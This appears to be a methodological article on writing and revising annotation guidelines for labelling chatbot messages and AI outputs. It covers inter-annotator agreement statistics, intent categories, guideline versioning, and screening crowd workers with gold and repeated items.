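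Researchers can also be too quick to assume that a disagreement is real rather than caused by an unclear guideline. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* treats the disagreement that remains after the pilot as real, partly because all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence because an unclear rule usually has two plausible readings, so it would split five people three to two, not five ways. A better test is to write a rule that would settle the split and give it to new annotators. If they agree, and the rule matches what the developer wants, the guideline was at fault.

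### When to stop

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) advises that two rounds of testing are usually enough. It recommends a kappa of at least 0.8 and calls 0.6 acceptable, but a fixed threshold has the same weaknesses as any verbal scale for kappa. Agreement also doesn't always rise with each round. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators learned to recognise psychological defences in supportive conversations over four rounds, each with ten new dialogues. Kappa fell to 0.426 in the second round, after a change to the procedure, then rose to 0.642 in the third and 0.667 in the fourth. It was 0.639 in the main collection, which suggests that the guideline had stopped improving by the third round. But the annotators also saw a program's suggested labels in the main collection, which could have raised their agreement.

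A practical point to stop revising the guideline is when two fresh random batches of 50 items in a row contain no disagreement that a new or clearer rule would settle. If 100 random items contain no such disagreement, researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all items do. The remaining disagreements then come from careless errors, which call for checks on workers, or from real ambiguity. If agreement is still too low for the intended use, researchers need to change the task, for example by merging categories that people can't tell apart, because more editing won't help.

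This rule detects only problems that make people disagree. If everyone misreads a sentence the same way, the guideline will pass, so the person who defined the task should also read some items on which everyone agreed.

### An experiment with a revised guideline

Nakamura and colleagues tested how much revising a guideline could improve agreement. They chose one of their political-science tasks, on which three coders had reached an alpha of only about 0.27. The coders read texts recording what American officials told their leaders during Cold War crises, and decided whether each was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. The researchers say the revised guideline had clearer definitions, more explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for texts that mixed the two subjects. The same three people and 13 language models then labelled the same 100 texts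 again.

Alpha among the three coders rose to about 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

The coders were the researchers, and they had seen all the texts before. Familiarity with the texts and with the purpose of the revision may explain part of their improvement. It can't have helped the models directly, because they don't remember their earlier labelling, but the models' answers were compared with the coders' new labels. If those labels became more consistent for any reason, a model could match them more often without changing its own answers. The models' gain is therefore not fully independent of the coders' gain.

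A smaller experiment in the appendix avoids both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 10 crowd workers from CloudResearch Connect to the original guideline and 12 to the revision. Both groups labelled the same 20 texts, half of them chosen because models disagreed about them.

| Crowd workers | Original guideline | Revised guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement per text (Gini impurity) | 0.418 | 0.288 |
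| Alpha among workers | 0.047 | 0.355 |
| Agreement with the researchers' labels | 60.3% | 65.8% |

Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of workers who answer "yes". It is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when they split evenly. The fall from 0.418 to 0.288 is roughly a change from a 70–30 split to an 83–17 split. This is good evidence that the revision itself improved consistency, since none of the workers had labelled the texts before. But the groups were small, and the significance test treats the texts as the sample, so it doesn't allow for the chance that one group had a few unusually careful workers.

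The evidence that workers also became more accurate is weaker. Their agreement with the researchers rose by 5.5 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 17. With the revised guideline, the three coders disagreed with the original study's label about as often as with each other, so they don't seem to have settled on an interpretation that only they shared.

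It is less clear which part of the revision worked. In the appendix, the original and revised guidelines have the same definition, rules and advice on mixed texts. The visible addition is four worked examples, two political and two military. Unless the appendix prints the wrong original, the experiment is evidence for adding examples rather than rewriting definitions.

### What discussion adds to the written text

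Most projects combine revision with group discussion. For *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web*, Jin, Jang and colleagues (2022) sorted 10,000 pages from hidden websites into ten topics, such as drugs and gambling. Ten annotators from a cyber threat analysis company labelled the same 50 pages, discussed their disagreements and revised the guideline. They did this three times, with new pages each time, and agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.67 to 0.72 to 0.88. The training took one month of a three-month project.

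The rise in agreement may have come from the revisions, the discussions, practice or an easier third batch. The annotators had also helped to choose the ten topics, so they knew more about the task than was in the guideline. Afterwards, each remaining page had only one annotator, and the project did not measure whether agreement stayed at 0.88.

Annotators who discuss items may agree on rules that never get written into the guideline. Suppose a group discusses the career-advice item and decides that someone who asks for five ideas would be happy with four good ones. They all apply this rule and agreement rises, but nobody adds it to the guideline. A crowd worker who receives only the text will still require five ideas and disagree with the group. Nakamura and colleagues banned discussion among their coders because a shared interpretation outside the guideline would have given the human coders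 information that the models lacked.

New annotators can reveal such habits. In a simple test, at least two newcomers receive only the finished guideline and label a fresh batch alongside the experienced group. If the newcomers agree with each other but not with the group, the guideline is clear but the group no longer follows it. If they agree with neither each other nor the group, either the guideline is unclear or they need practice. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends improving the guideline rather than retraining newcomers when their agreement is too low. This suits crowd work, where a project may need hundreds of newcomers. The last pilot should therefore use workers from the platform that will supply the labels, under the same conditions and with no more contact than the main workers will have.

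Groups can still benefit from discussion if they write each decision from a meeting into the guideline before anyone uses it. Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) worked in this order in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*. Their annotators, who specialised in mental illness stigma, labelled news articles and Reddit posts over four rounds. After the third round, the team found that many disagreements were about whether a text expressed stigma or described someone's experience of it. The team added an explicit rule for this to the guideline, and the annotators then practised applying it to borderline cases before the fourth round.

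### Using models to find unclear rules

In a random pilot, annotators spend most of their effort on easy items. Language models can label thousands of items cheaply, and people often disagree on the items where different models disagree. In Nakamura and colleagues' seven tasks with the highest human agreement, disagreement among the 13 models, measured by average Gini impurity, was 0.075 when the three coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. The contrast was almost the same in the other seven tasks. Five subject specialists who labeled texts from two of the tasks agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60% on texts where the models disagreed most.

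Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people label a random sample first, since the models need a reasonable guideline to work from. Researchers then exclude any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, because its disagreements may only show that it can't follow instructions. They run the remaining models on more of the data and read the items that the models label differently.

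He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used this method to revise a guideline for labelling tutoring conversations. Six models labelled 6,595 utterances with an early draft. The researchers scored disagreement on each utterance as

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each chooses a different label. With six models, a five-to-one split scores 0.25, an even split between two labels 0.39, and an even split among three labels 0.61.

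Experts labelled some of the most disputed utterances and explained their reasoning, and a language model used the explanations to rewrite the guideline. Models applying the rewritten guideline matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a guideline that two experts had revised by hand over six months. The new method needed only a few extra hours of expert time. Without expert labels, two automatic methods for improving instructions produced guidelines that did worse than the first draft.

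This comparison measured how well models follow each guideline. A guideline that a model wrote for other models may be too long or too detailed for crowd workers, so a project that plans to use them still has to pilot the guideline with them.

Model disagreement also misses some problems. If every model counts "find a mentor" and "look for someone experienced to guide you" as two ideas, the item will look easy. People should therefore also check a random sample of the items the models agree on.

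### Results that depend on ambiguous items

Some items stay ambiguous however good the guideline is. A team could add a rule that all unclear cases count as "no", which would raise agreement, but the labels would then record a convention that has little to do with the question. When the labels feed into a statistic, such as how often one model beats another, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the range of results that the ambiguous items allow:

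lowest = (clear wins) / (all items)

highest = (clear wins + ambiguous items) / (all items)

Suppose annotators compare two models on 500 prompts. The guideline gives a clear answer in 440 comparisons, and the new model wins 240 of them. If the old model won all 60 ambiguous comparisons, the new model's overall win rate would be 48%. If the new model won them all, its rate would be 60%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the new model is better. Dropping the ambiguous items would have given a win rate of 54.5% (240 of 440) and hidden this uncertainty.

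The range covers ambiguity only. Ordinary sampling error comes on top of it, as do any mistakes on the clear items.

People can't check every item in a large dataset for ambiguity, but researchers can use model disagreement as a first estimate and correct it with a random sample that people review. Suppose the models disagree on 12% of 10,000 comparisons. People review a random sample of 200 and judge 15% ambiguous, while the models disagree on 11% of them. The models' estimate is 4 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected figure for the whole dataset is 12% + 4% = 16%, and the range of possible results is 16 points wide.

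The range can be too wide to support any conclusion. Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a study of which countries present climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches. They judged 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous, and different defensible readings of such passages could reverse the direction of an estimated effect. Reviewers should still mark an item as ambiguous when in doubt, because missing an ambiguous item can produce false confidence, while an unnecessary mark only widens the range.

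### Versions and old labels

Guidelines often change after the main collection has started, because workers find cases that the pilot missed. Each stored label should include the version number of the guideline the worker used. A change log should list the date, the old and new wording, the item that prompted the change and the kinds of item it could affect. A simple numbering system gives a new whole number, such as 2.0, to any change that could alter a label, and a new decimal, such as 1.1, to corrections of spelling or layout. Adding an example should also get a new whole number, since examples influence workers as much as rules do.

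Motger and colleagues kept later changes few and small so that new labels would remain consistent with old ones. This saves money but leaves known defects in place. The alternative is to redo the labels that a change affects, as Donhauser and colleagues did with a set of 924 sentences. While two annotators worked through the set in five batches, they refined the rules on which words to mark, then revised 48 sentences, or about 5%. The new rules affected only where a marked phrase began and ended, so the annotators left the topic and sentiment labels unchanged.

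With a good change log, workers can redo only the labels that a new rule affects. Suppose a developer adds the rule "count ideas, not lines" after collecting 20,000 comparisons. The rule affects only prompts that ask for a number of ideas, so if those make up 8% of the data, workers need to redo 1,600 comparisons.

When researchers can't tell which labels a guideline change affects, they can have two random groups of new workers relabel 200 old items, the first using the old guideline and the second using the new one. They need the first group because people never reproduce earlier labels perfectly, even under the same guideline. If the first group matches the stored labels 80% of the time and the second 79%, the change made little difference and the old labels can stay. If the second group matches only 65%, the old labels follow a different standard, and the researchers should redo them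 or leave them out.

A few labels from an older version of the guideline are acceptable in training data. In a test set, researchers should redo every label that the revision affects, because otherwise a model that follows the current rule will be marked wrong.

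## How do annotators label what a user wants?

Annotators sort messages into categories of intent, such as "brainstorming" or "translation", and judge whether an output did what the user meant. Agreement on the category doesn't guarantee agreement on the output. For example, two annotators may both label a request for five career ideas as brainstorming but disagree about whether three detailed ideas satisfied it.

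Annotators who label intent or preference are guessing about a user who isn't there. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort about 1.1 million messages by user intent, and they acknowledge that they never observe the true intent. Annotators who agree may therefore have made the same wrong guess.

Users could label their own intent. *Authors Should Annotate* (2025) describes a system in which a language model picks out relevant messages in a chatbot conversation, writes a question about the user's request and immediately shows it to the user. This replaces a stranger's guess with the author's own account. But the labels cover only the messages that the model picks and the users who answer. Those users haven't studied a guideline, so two people with the same aim may describe it differently. Most projects can't use this method because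 they have only stored messages, which they label long after the user has left.

### Where the categories come from

Researchers can write the list of categories themselves, as the InstructGPT team did with its ten use cases. Such categories can overlap. Among the team's sample prompts, a question about the key points to know when studying Ancient Greece counts as brainstorming, while one about the indigenous people of New Zealand counts as open question answering. Both are requests for facts, so an annotator who knew only the category names could reasonably swap the labels.

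Search companies have long used intent categories. Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results distinguish queries to know something, to do something and to reach a particular website. Each category calls for a different kind of result: an explanation, a page where the user can buy or download something, or one specific site. But someone who types the name of a shop could want any of the three.

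Other developers start from what people write. For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers for questions and commands they might give an AI assistant, then grouped them by hand into 150 intents. For *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how people use Microsoft's workplace chatbot. They combined two sets of categories, one that a language model had derived from public conversations and one from Microsoft's product managers, which made the list relevant to both the product and users.

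A fixed list of categories can hide topics its writers didn't think to count. *How People Use ChatGPT* by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, a later study with the same title as OpenAI's, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It applied OpenAI's 24 categories and also used software to group the conversations by topic without a list. Health and wellness was the most common theme in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%). OpenAI's list has a category for health, fitness, beauty and self-care under practical guidance, but a factual question about a disease can go under "specific info" instead, so no single category shows how much people ask about health.

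### Broad and narrow categories

Many lists have two levels. Chatterji and colleagues sort each message into one of the 24 categories, then group the categories into seven topics. Suppose one annotator labels the career request "how-to advice" and another labels it "creative ideation". Both categories belong to practical guidance, so the annotators agree on the topic. A third annotator who chooses "relationships and personal reflection" disagrees with them on the topic too, because that category belongs to self-expression.

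Merging categories improves agreement only if it combines the ones annotators confuse. *A Pointer Network-based Approach for Joint Extraction and Detection* (2024) groups the narrow intents of a banking dataset into broad ones. It puts "pending card payment" with card problems and "pending cash withdrawal" with general enquiries, so the broader list doesn't help an annotator who can't tell whether a customer's pending transaction was a payment or a withdrawal.

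BANKING77, a dataset of customer queries to a bank, is a standard test for programs that recognise intent. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced the dataset and describes it as 13,083 queries in 77 categories, some of which partly overlap. For example, one category covers wrong exchange rates on card payments and another covers wrong rates on cash withdrawals, so a customer who writes only "you used the wrong rate" fits both.

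In 2022, Ying and Thomas criticised the accuracy of some of these labels. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) mentions the criticism but keeps the original labels so that its results can be compared with earlier work. Where categories overlap, a disputed label may still be defensible. For example, a message that says only "you used the wrong rate" could reasonably go in either exchange-rate category.

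Testing on fewer categories can make the same dataset look easy. In *RuleChef* (2026), a language model given only written instructions matched over 98% of the labels on 200 queries from 25 of the 77 intents. Leaving out the other 52 removes many similar intents that a model or an annotator might confuse with the right answer, so this score is weak evidence of whether the full set of labels is sound.

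### Messages with several intents

A bank customer who asks to close a savings account and move the leftover money to a checking account is making two requests, so the message could carry two labels. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) takes this example from another banking dataset. If the form accepts only one label, one annotator may choose the request that comes first and another the one that matters more.

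When a message fits several intents, a guideline can give a rule for choosing one, such as "choose the request that the user would be most annoyed to see ignored", or let annotators tick every intent that applies. The dataset *NLU++* (2022) goes further and splits intents into smaller parts, each with its own label. "I need to increase my overdraft" gets the labels "change", "overdraft" and "higher", while "Make it higher" gets only "change" and "higher". Annotators don't have to guess what "it" refers to, though a program acting on the message still has to resolve the reference.

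Counting is harder when a message can have several labels. If a message with three intents counts three times, talkative users carry more weight. In their tally of work activities, Counts and colleagues gave each of the k activities in a conversation a weight of 1/k, so every conversation counted once.

Researchers can measure agreement on each intent separately, as a yes-or-no question. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) did this by comparing the majority vote of three language models with one researcher's labels on 60 messages from people who consulted a chatbot while playing board games. Kappa was 0.93 for requests for a solution, such as "What is my best move here?", but only 0.56 for questions that reveal a gap in the player's knowledge. Annotators can recognize a request for a move from its wording, but to label a knowledge gap they must infer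 what the player knows.

### How much of the conversation to show

The message "10 more" is unclear on its own, but after a request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers, it means ten more activities. Chatterji and colleagues use this example to explain why they gave their models up to ten earlier messages, each cut to at most 5,000 characters. Counts and colleagues included three other prompts by the same user as context.

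Annotators can also give context more weight than the literal wording of a request. *Codebook reference*, a set of rules for labelling chatbot conversations, tells annotators to look at all the user's turns. If someone has spent the conversation changing a Python program and then writes "give me a line graph", the annotator may infer that the user wants code that draws the graph.

It is reasonable to show annotators the whole conversation when the aim is to find out what people use chatbots for. When they judge an output, they should see only the messages up to the one the model was answering, because later messages can reveal information the model didn't have. For example, a user might ask for a "light" summary, get a short one and reply "no, I meant a funny summary". An annotator who has read that reply will unfairly mark down a summary that was sensible at the time.

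Annotators sometimes need context from outside the conversation. For *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* (2026), an outside assessor sorted 147 requests for information into 20 categories and reached a kappa of 0.84 with the researchers. The researchers showed the assessor the task behind each request because they considered it essential to interpreting what people wanted. A crowd worker who saw only the request would probably have agreed with them less.

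### "Unclear" and "none of these"

Every list of intents needs two extra labels for messages that annotators can't assign to a listed intent. Annotators choose "unclear" when they can't tell what the user wants, and "none of these" when the request is clear but isn't on the list. An unclear message needs more context or a question to the user, while many clear messages outside the list may call for a new category.

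InstructGPT's list had only "other" for both unclear prompts and clear prompts that fit no other category. Its sample prompts in that category include "start with where", which no one could interpret with confidence, and a clear request to look up "cowboy" on Google. Annotators recorded doubt in separate metadata (extra labels describing each prompt), but the fields changed during the project. They marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts "ambiguous" and 7.9% of the test prompts "intent unclear", and neither set has a figure for the other field. These percentages may not be comparable, because a prompt with two clear readings is ambiguous but still intelligible, and annotators may have treated the two questions differently. "Requests advice" has a figure only for the test set (3.9%), so its frequency in the training prompts is unknown.

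Larson and colleagues built their dataset, CLINC150, around messages that fit no category. It has 22,500 queries spread evenly over 150 intents, in ten areas such as travel and banking, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries that match none of them. The out-of-scope queries include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". The second resembles a supported request to send mom a text.

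Some of the out-of-scope queries were mistakes that the researchers kept, where a worker tried to write a query for one of the 150 intents but it matched none of them. The researchers also asked workers directly for queries on other subjects, but only about 69% of those were out of scope. The labeler had to know every intent on the list, because "none of these" is correct only if all 150 are wrong. A crowd worker who forgets one intent will use "none of these" too often.

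In 2019, a classifier built on the language model BERT identified the right intent for 96.9% of in-scope queries but recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones, and treated the rest as requests it supported. Increasing the out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250 raised out-of-scope recognition to 59.2%. The best system in the study reached 66%.

These proportions depend on how the researchers chose the messages. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* used banking conversations in which 63% of utterances matched no intent on the list, mostly because people also chat, greet each other and hesitate. In Microsoft's workplace data, about 8% of prompts were classed as ambiguous or other. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) points out that some researchers have discarded CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. This raises scores and removes the kind of message that a deployed assistant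 is most likely to get wrong.

Guidelines should also specify how unsure an annotator must be before choosing "unclear". *Codebook reference* tells annotators not to apply a label if the user's wording leaves them unsure. This rule avoids false positives but undercounts intents that people tend to express vaguely.

### Six messages and one rule

Chatterji and colleagues separate "seeking information" from "practical guidance" by asking whether the answer should be the same for all users or tailored to one. For example, a request for the Boston Marathon qualifying times by age and gender is seeking information, while a request for a training plan for a particular runner is practical guidance.

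A guideline could turn this distinction into a rule:

> Read the earlier messages first. Choose "information" if a reference work could answer the question, and everyone who fits the description would get the same answer. Choose "guidance" if a good answer depends on this user's goals or circumstances, even if the user hasn't described them yet. If you can't tell what the user wants, choose "unclear". If you can tell but neither category fits, choose "none of these".

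Here is how it applies to six invented messages to a running assistant:

| Message | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "im 41 f what time do i need for boston" | Information | A table gives every 41-year-old woman the same answer |
| "Make me a 12 week plan, I run 3x a week and have a bad knee" | Guidance | The plan has to suit the runner |
| "which shoes should i get" | Guidance | The answer depends on the runner's feet and budget |
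| "10 more" (after a list of past winners) | Information | The user wants more of the same list |
| "marathon" | Unclear | The user could want anything from a definition to a plan |
| "cancel my entry for sunday pls" | None of these | The user wants an action |

Annotators need the rule only for the first and third messages. An annotator who goes by whether the user mentions personal details would mislabel the Boston question as guidance and the shoe question as information, but would label the other four messages the same way as a colleague who follows the rule.

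The rule doesn't settle every case. Any reference work has a general answer to "Is ibuprofen ok before a long run", but a careful adviser would ask about the runner's health. Annotators could decide this case if the guidelines added one sentence: "Label the question the user asked, not the question an expert would ask in return."

The same study's other list is harder to apply to the career request. It has three categories: asking (for information or advice), doing (having the model produce something) and expressing. Someone who wants five ideas for their career is asking for advice, but "list five ideas" also sounds like a request to produce text, which would be doing. The published definitions fit asking slightly better, since the ideas would help the user make a decision.

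### How well people agree about chatbot messages

To check their classifiers, Chatterji and colleagues had in-house annotators label messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows the validation results as reproduced in the online notes *Inter-Annotator Agreement*. The last column compares the classifier with the most common human answer.

| Judgement | Options | Messages | Fleiss' kappa, people only | Kappa, model and most common answer |
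|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to work? | 2 | 149 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 3 | 149 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic | 7 | 149 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| General work activity | 41 | 100 | 0.33 | Not available |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | 100 | 0.34 | Not available |
| Was the user satisfied? | 3, with "unknown" | 149 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Agreement falls as the lists of categories get longer, until the work activities, where reducing 332 categories to 41 did not change kappa. Merging categories can only raise raw agreement, but it also raises the agreement expected by chance, and here the two effects cancelled out. Kappa would have risen if annotators had mostly confused neighbouring activities within the same general group, so they must often have disagreed about the general kind of work as well.

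Agreement was lowest, barely above chance, on the judgement with only three options, in which annotators decided from the conversation whether the user seemed satisfied with the response. Of the six judgements, this is the closest to asking whether an output did what the user meant. The result suggests that people can often agree on what kind of request they are reading while having little idea whether the answer met it. The classifier did no better, so the study's finding that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one by July 2025 needs other support. Users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the researchers also examined, are better evidence because they come from the person concerned.

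The most common answer is easier to match than one person's, so the last column doesn't show that the model labels better than people do. The margins of error are also wide with 149 messages, and the human kappa for topics ranges from 0.38 to 0.53.

WildChat may also not represent ordinary use well. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella estimate that it overrepresents programming by a factor of four to seven compared with their own, broader sample. Requests for code are probably easier to recognise than requests for personal advice. If so, annotators would agree less on typical messages than the table implies.

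Yet much of what is known about how people use chatbots now comes from classifiers of this kind. OpenAI updates its figures regularly, and the October 2026 version of its *Signals individual data* covers messages up to September 2026. Anthropic also checked its classifiers on WildChat for a 2025 study of 4.5 million conversations. It revised its definitions until people and its model Claude agreed more than 80% of the time, a level that is easier to reach with two categories than with twenty.

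### Why some long lists work

Agreement depends on more than the number of categories. In *OnCoCo 1.0* (2025), two trained annotators sorted messages from online counselling into 66 categories and reached an average kappa of 0.84. They agreed more on greetings and formalities than on categories such as encouraging clients to use their own strengths, so the easier categories raised the average.

For *Intent-Driven Semantic ID Generation for Grounded Conversational News Recommendation* (2026), seven experts labelled 500 dialogues. Fleiss' kappa was 0.81 on six intents and 0.91 on the simpler question of whether the user had stated the intent or left it implicit. The guideline tied each intent to something annotators could see, such as the length of the user's history or whether the conversation contained a list of candidate articles. This is an effective way to get agreement, but the label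 then records the visible sign, which may not match what the user wants. For example, a new user who knows exactly what to read is still labelled as someone with no history.

By contrast, two annotators in *Why2Speak* (2026) agreed little, even though they had only five categories and a "none" option. They classified the ways an assistant might step into a conversation, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Kappa was 0.23 on the items that neither annotator marked "none". One annotator used "synthesis and reframing" for 16 of 120 items and the other for 36, and on 13 items one chose synthesis while the other chose supplying data. Almost any useful summary does both, so the boundary needs a rule, such as "choose synthesis only if the message draws a conclusion that none of the facts states alone".

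Users' beliefs are harder to infer than their requests. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), three researchers looked for signs that a user misunderstood what the chatbot could do, for example by assuming it had run a program. Their agreement on 30 conversations, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.62 to 0.72 after they discussed the conversations and revised the guideline.

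All these annotators were researchers, experts or trained staff. Crowd workers with a few minutes' training would probably find the inferences harder.

### Harmful intent

"How do I get into a locked phone?" could come from the phone's owner, a worried parent or a thief, and even a careful annotator can't tell which from the words alone. The InstructGPT team dropped its question about potentially harmful outputs because answering it required similar guesswork.

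Annotators can find it easier to judge the response than what the user wants. In *LoCar* (2026), a test of voice assistants in cars, annotators agreed well on whether the assistant had responded properly to a harmful question. They agreed less on whether it had asked for clarification in the right way, because several responses could be partly acceptable. But agreement on how an assistant handled a harmful question doesn't show that annotators would agree on why the user asked it.

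Guidelines can avoid some of the guesswork by splitting "harmful intent" into two questions:

1. Would a full answer give serious help to someone who wanted to cause harm?
2. Does the user state or clearly imply a harmful purpose?

Annotators can judge separately whether a full answer could seriously help someone do harm and whether the user's purpose is unkind. For a question about getting into a locked phone, an annotator might answer yes to the first and no to the second. For "how do i get into my ex's phone without her knowing", both answers are yes. If someone asks how to make a friend feel guilty for missing a party, only the second might be yes, because the purpose is unkind but a full answer gives little serious help. A single "harmful" label would force annotators to weigh the two questions against each other, and different annotators would weigh them differently.

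"No purpose stated" should be an ordinary answer to the second question, so that annotators don't guess the purpose from assumptions about the kind of person who would ask. The guideline also needs a rule for pasted prompts. *Codebook reference* tells annotators to treat a pasted prompt as the user's actual request, even if it is a template for getting around a chatbot's safety rules. Under that rule, a researcher testing the chatbot and a person who wants the forbidden answer get the same label, because the label describes only the request, which the annotator can read, and not what the person meant to do with the answer.

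## How are workers selected, trained and checked?

A good guideline doesn't help if workers misread it or stop consulting it. Projects therefore also screen workers, train them and check their labels. Each of the usual devices catches some problems and misses others:

| Device | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform filter | The wrong country or language, or a record of rejected work | People who do well on other tasks but not on this one |
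| Qualification test | People who misunderstand the guideline or lack the skill | People who try hard only during the test |
| Paid training round | Misunderstandings that feedback can correct | Habits that form later |
| Gold item | Careless or confused work during collection | Poor judgement on harder items |
| Attention check, such as "choose B to show that you are reading" | People who click without reading | People who read quickly and guess |
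| Repeated item | Erratic answers | A mistake the worker makes every time |
| Audit, in which a trusted annotator rereads some labels | Most kinds of error | Errors outside the sample |
| Channel for questions | Gaps in the guideline | Misunderstandings that workers haven't noticed |

### Filters and entry tests

Platform filters are cheap but let through many unsuitable workers. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, accepted only Mechanical Turk workers in the US, the UK or Canada who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. When 200 of these workers took a five-question reading-comprehension test for one task, 40% failed to get the three right answers needed to pass.

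How well a pass mark screens out guessing depends on the number of options. In the main task, each question had four answers and an "invalid question" option. Someone guessing among five options has about a 6% chance of getting at least three of five questions right. With two options, as in most preference tasks, the chance is 50%.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set a stricter test for a simpler task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Contractors judged whether the last sentence of a story excerpt introduced an injury. New contractors had to match the researchers' answers on all ten test excerpts. The team also audited some of each contractor's later labels.

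A worker who is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten on the first attempt (0.9¹⁰). The strict test was reasonable because the task had clear answers, with two labellers disagreeing only 0.4% of the time on ordinary test excerpts. It would be a poor test for preferences, because if careful people match the researchers on 73% of comparisons, only about 4% of them would pass.

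The InstructGPT team set a lower bar and looked for a particular kind of person. It wanted contractors who would notice sensitive content, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and it judged candidates on four criteria:

1. How often they agreed with the researchers about which prompts and outputs were sensitive.
2. How often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of outputs.
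3. How well they answered sensitive prompts themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7.
4. Which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two criteria and a score of 6 on the third, and made the final choice subjectively. They included the fourth criterion because they wanted a team that could recognise offence to many groups, but they could not legally hire by demographic characteristics. Self-assessment is a doubtful substitute, because Nangia and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers who performed poorly overestimated their own ability.

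The screening did not visibly improve agreement. The held-out labelers, who came from the same vendors but took no test, agreed with each other more often than the screened labelers did. The two groups may have judged different outputs, so this doesn't show that screening did harm. The screening may also have served its real purpose of finding people who are alert to sensitive content, who need not agree more about which answer is better. But this result gives a developer who wants higher agreement no reason to copy the test. A project can check its own screening by having a few candidates who failed label some of the same items as those who passed.

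### How many gold items does a project need?

Suppose a developer wants to keep workers who are right 90% of the time and drop those who are right 70% of the time. Luck can hide this difference on a short test. If a worker's accuracy is p, the chance of getting exactly x of n gold items right is

C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. Adding up these chances from the pass mark to n gives the chance of passing:

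| Gold items | Pass mark | 90% worker passes | 70% worker passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 53% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% |
| 20 | 17 | 87% | 11% |
| 40 | 33 | 96% | 6% |

It takes about 40 gold items to reduce the risks of rejecting a good worker and keeping a bad one to around 5% each. If one item in ten is gold, a worker who is 70% accurate will have labelled 360 real items by the fortieth gold item, and got about 108 of them wrong.

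Developers can shorten the wait by putting more gold items at the start and updating the odds after each answer. A right answer is 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 times as likely from a worker with 90% accuracy as from one with 70%, and a wrong answer is three times as likely from the weaker worker. Starting from even odds, 12 right answers in a row make it 20 to 1 that the worker is the better one, and three wrong answers in a row make it 27 to 1 that the worker is the weaker one. If the developer stops at odds of 19 to 1, most decisions take 20 to 25 gold items on average, with about the same error rates.

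Nangia and colleagues made 10% of their items gold, meaning the correct answers were already known, and removed workers who scored below 50% on them. Only seven people lost access. A threshold this low catches people who are guessing but almost never removes a worker who is right 70% of the time.

### Gold items for preferences

Gold items need a right answer, which many comparisons don't have. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) show why this matters with a simple model in which an annotator either judges an item properly or picks at random. If every careful reader would choose the same output, an annotator who judges 80% of items properly is right 90% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), and one who judges 40% properly is right 70% of the time.

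Suppose the developer instead uses ordinary comparisons as gold items, and careful readers choose the "correct" output only 75% of the time. The same two workers are now right 70% and 60% of the time, and telling them apart with the same confidence takes about 240 items rather than 40.

Liu and colleagues recommend gold items that have highly certain answers and that look like the rest of the work, so workers can't save their effort for the test. They used a reward model to help select such items and tested them with workers on Prolific. The gold items were better than traditional attention checks at revealing how workers behaved.

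Gold items with obvious answers test whether workers are paying attention, but an attentive worker can still judge close comparisons badly. If the items are selected with a reward model that favours long outputs, the longer output may win most of them, and a worker who always picks the longer output will pass. Developers should include some gold items that the shorter output wins.

Developers can also check workers by showing them the same item twice. Unlike gold items, repeated items don't need a known answer, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) considers them as an alternative to checks by experts. On comparisons with a clear winner, a worker who is right 90% of the time gives the same answer twice 82% of the time, while one who is right 70% of the time does so 58% of the time. As a result, 35 to 40 repeats separate the two workers about as well as 40 gold items. The developer should swap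 the two outputs the second time, because otherwise a worker who always clicks the left-hand output will look perfectly consistent.

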